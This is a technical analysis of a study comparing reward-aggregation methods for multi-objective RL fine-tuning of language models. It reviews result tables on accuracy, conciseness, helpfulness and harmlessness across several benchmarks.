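These figures come from single runs, and the test set had only 100 problems, so a gap of 0.02 amounts to two problems. Over three runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER's results depended on its target for accuracy:

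| Accuracy target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Conciseness | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equally weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 (default) | 38% | 0.351 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

The default target made no difference because covariance never reached the targets of 0.20 and above, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step. With these targets, COVER works more like a schedule that keeps shifting weight to accuracy than like a controller. The natural baseline for the last row is a weighted sum that puts about 74% of the weight on accuracy from the start, but Lu and Jiang did not report one for MATH-500.

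They ran a similar test on IFEval, fixing the weights at COVER's own averages. COVER followed more of the instructions' constraints than the fixed-weight version (0.714 compared with 0.676) but scored lower for helpfulness (0.729 compared with 0.764). The timing of the weight changes may matter, but these results show no clear overall gain.

COVER slowed gradual declines better than sudden ones. On MBPP, it raised the final share of programs that passed their tests from 42% to 48%, but conciseness declined somewhat. On XSum, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and their overlap with the reference summaries fell from 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER. By step 10, when the first collapse occurred, the weight on overlap had risen to only 35%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 helped, but higher targets did not reliably prevent accuracy from collapsing.

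### Linear and non-linear rules in the comparison

On IFEval, the helpfulness score was based on word count and reached its maximum at 150 words, and conciseness again meant being shorter than the running average. The table shows results for the nine algorithms, each averaged over three runs.

| Algorithm | How it balances the objectives | Helpfulness | Constraints followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
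| Weighted sum | Equal fixed weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic reward weighting | Weights based on the objectives' gradients | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Lagrangian | Maximises constraints followed, with minimum scores for the rest | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | More weight on larger shortfalls | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| PAMA | Smallest non-negative advantage | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
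| MGDA | Shortest weighted average of gradients | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | Adjusts gradient sizes to even out learning speeds | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | Treats the choice of update as bargaining between objectives | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| FAMO | Aims for similar progress on every loss | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

The equally weighted sum had a lowest score of 0.69, higher than that of every other algorithm in the table except dynamic reward weighting. Smooth Tchebycheff and PAMA, the two algorithms closest to a worst-case rule, did worst on this measure. Tchebycheff training collapsed to one-token responses. When every response to a prompt is that short, they all get the same helpfulness score, so raising the weight on helpfulness can't restore helpfulness. The Lagrangian method fell short of its minimum of 0.85 for conciseness.

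These results suggest that a rule designed to protect the weakest objective may not do so in practice. On MATH-500, the Tchebycheff and Lagrangian methods protected accuracy but sacrificed brevity, and the Lagrangian method was designed with accuracy as its main goal. COVER with a target of 0.40 reached about the same accuracy using a weighted sum with more weight on accuracy, which suggests that much of the other two methods' advantage came from their balance between accuracy and brevity.

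The study is weaker evidence about non-linear rules in general. It did not include the power mean, Nash welfare or the worst score applied to each response. Nash-MTL applies a Nash product to the improvements from one update, not to the scores. Lu and Jiang implemented both Tchebycheff and the Lagrangian method as weighted sums whose weights depend on each batch's average rewards, so neither can favour a balanced response over a mixture of lopsided ones as per-response aggregation can.

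The usual reasons to emphasise low scores also don't fit these objectives well. Most of the tasks combine accuracy with brevity or clarity, and a long but correct solution isn't dangerous in the way that a helpful answer to a nerve-agent request is. A developer who cares mostly about accuracy would simply give it more weight.

PKU-SafeRLHF is the only dataset in the study with a reward for harmlessness, and Lu and Jiang report only the equally weighted sum and COVER on it:

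| Objective | Start | Weighted sum, final | COVER, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Helpfulness | 0.390 | 0.717 | 0.742 |
| Conciseness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Helpfulness here is scored by word count, and the score reaches its maximum at 120 words. The harmlessness score comes from a classifier that detects toxic language, so polite instructions for a crime could score well. The harmlessness score was already almost perfect, so it barely varied between responses and its covariance stayed near zero. Under COVER, this counts as a sign of trouble, so the method raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, to 71% of the total. The higher weight did no visible harm, because a reward that never varies has no effect on training whatever its weight. For the same reason, experiments on this dataset could not have shown that any aggregation rule protects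 harmlessness better than a weighted sum does.
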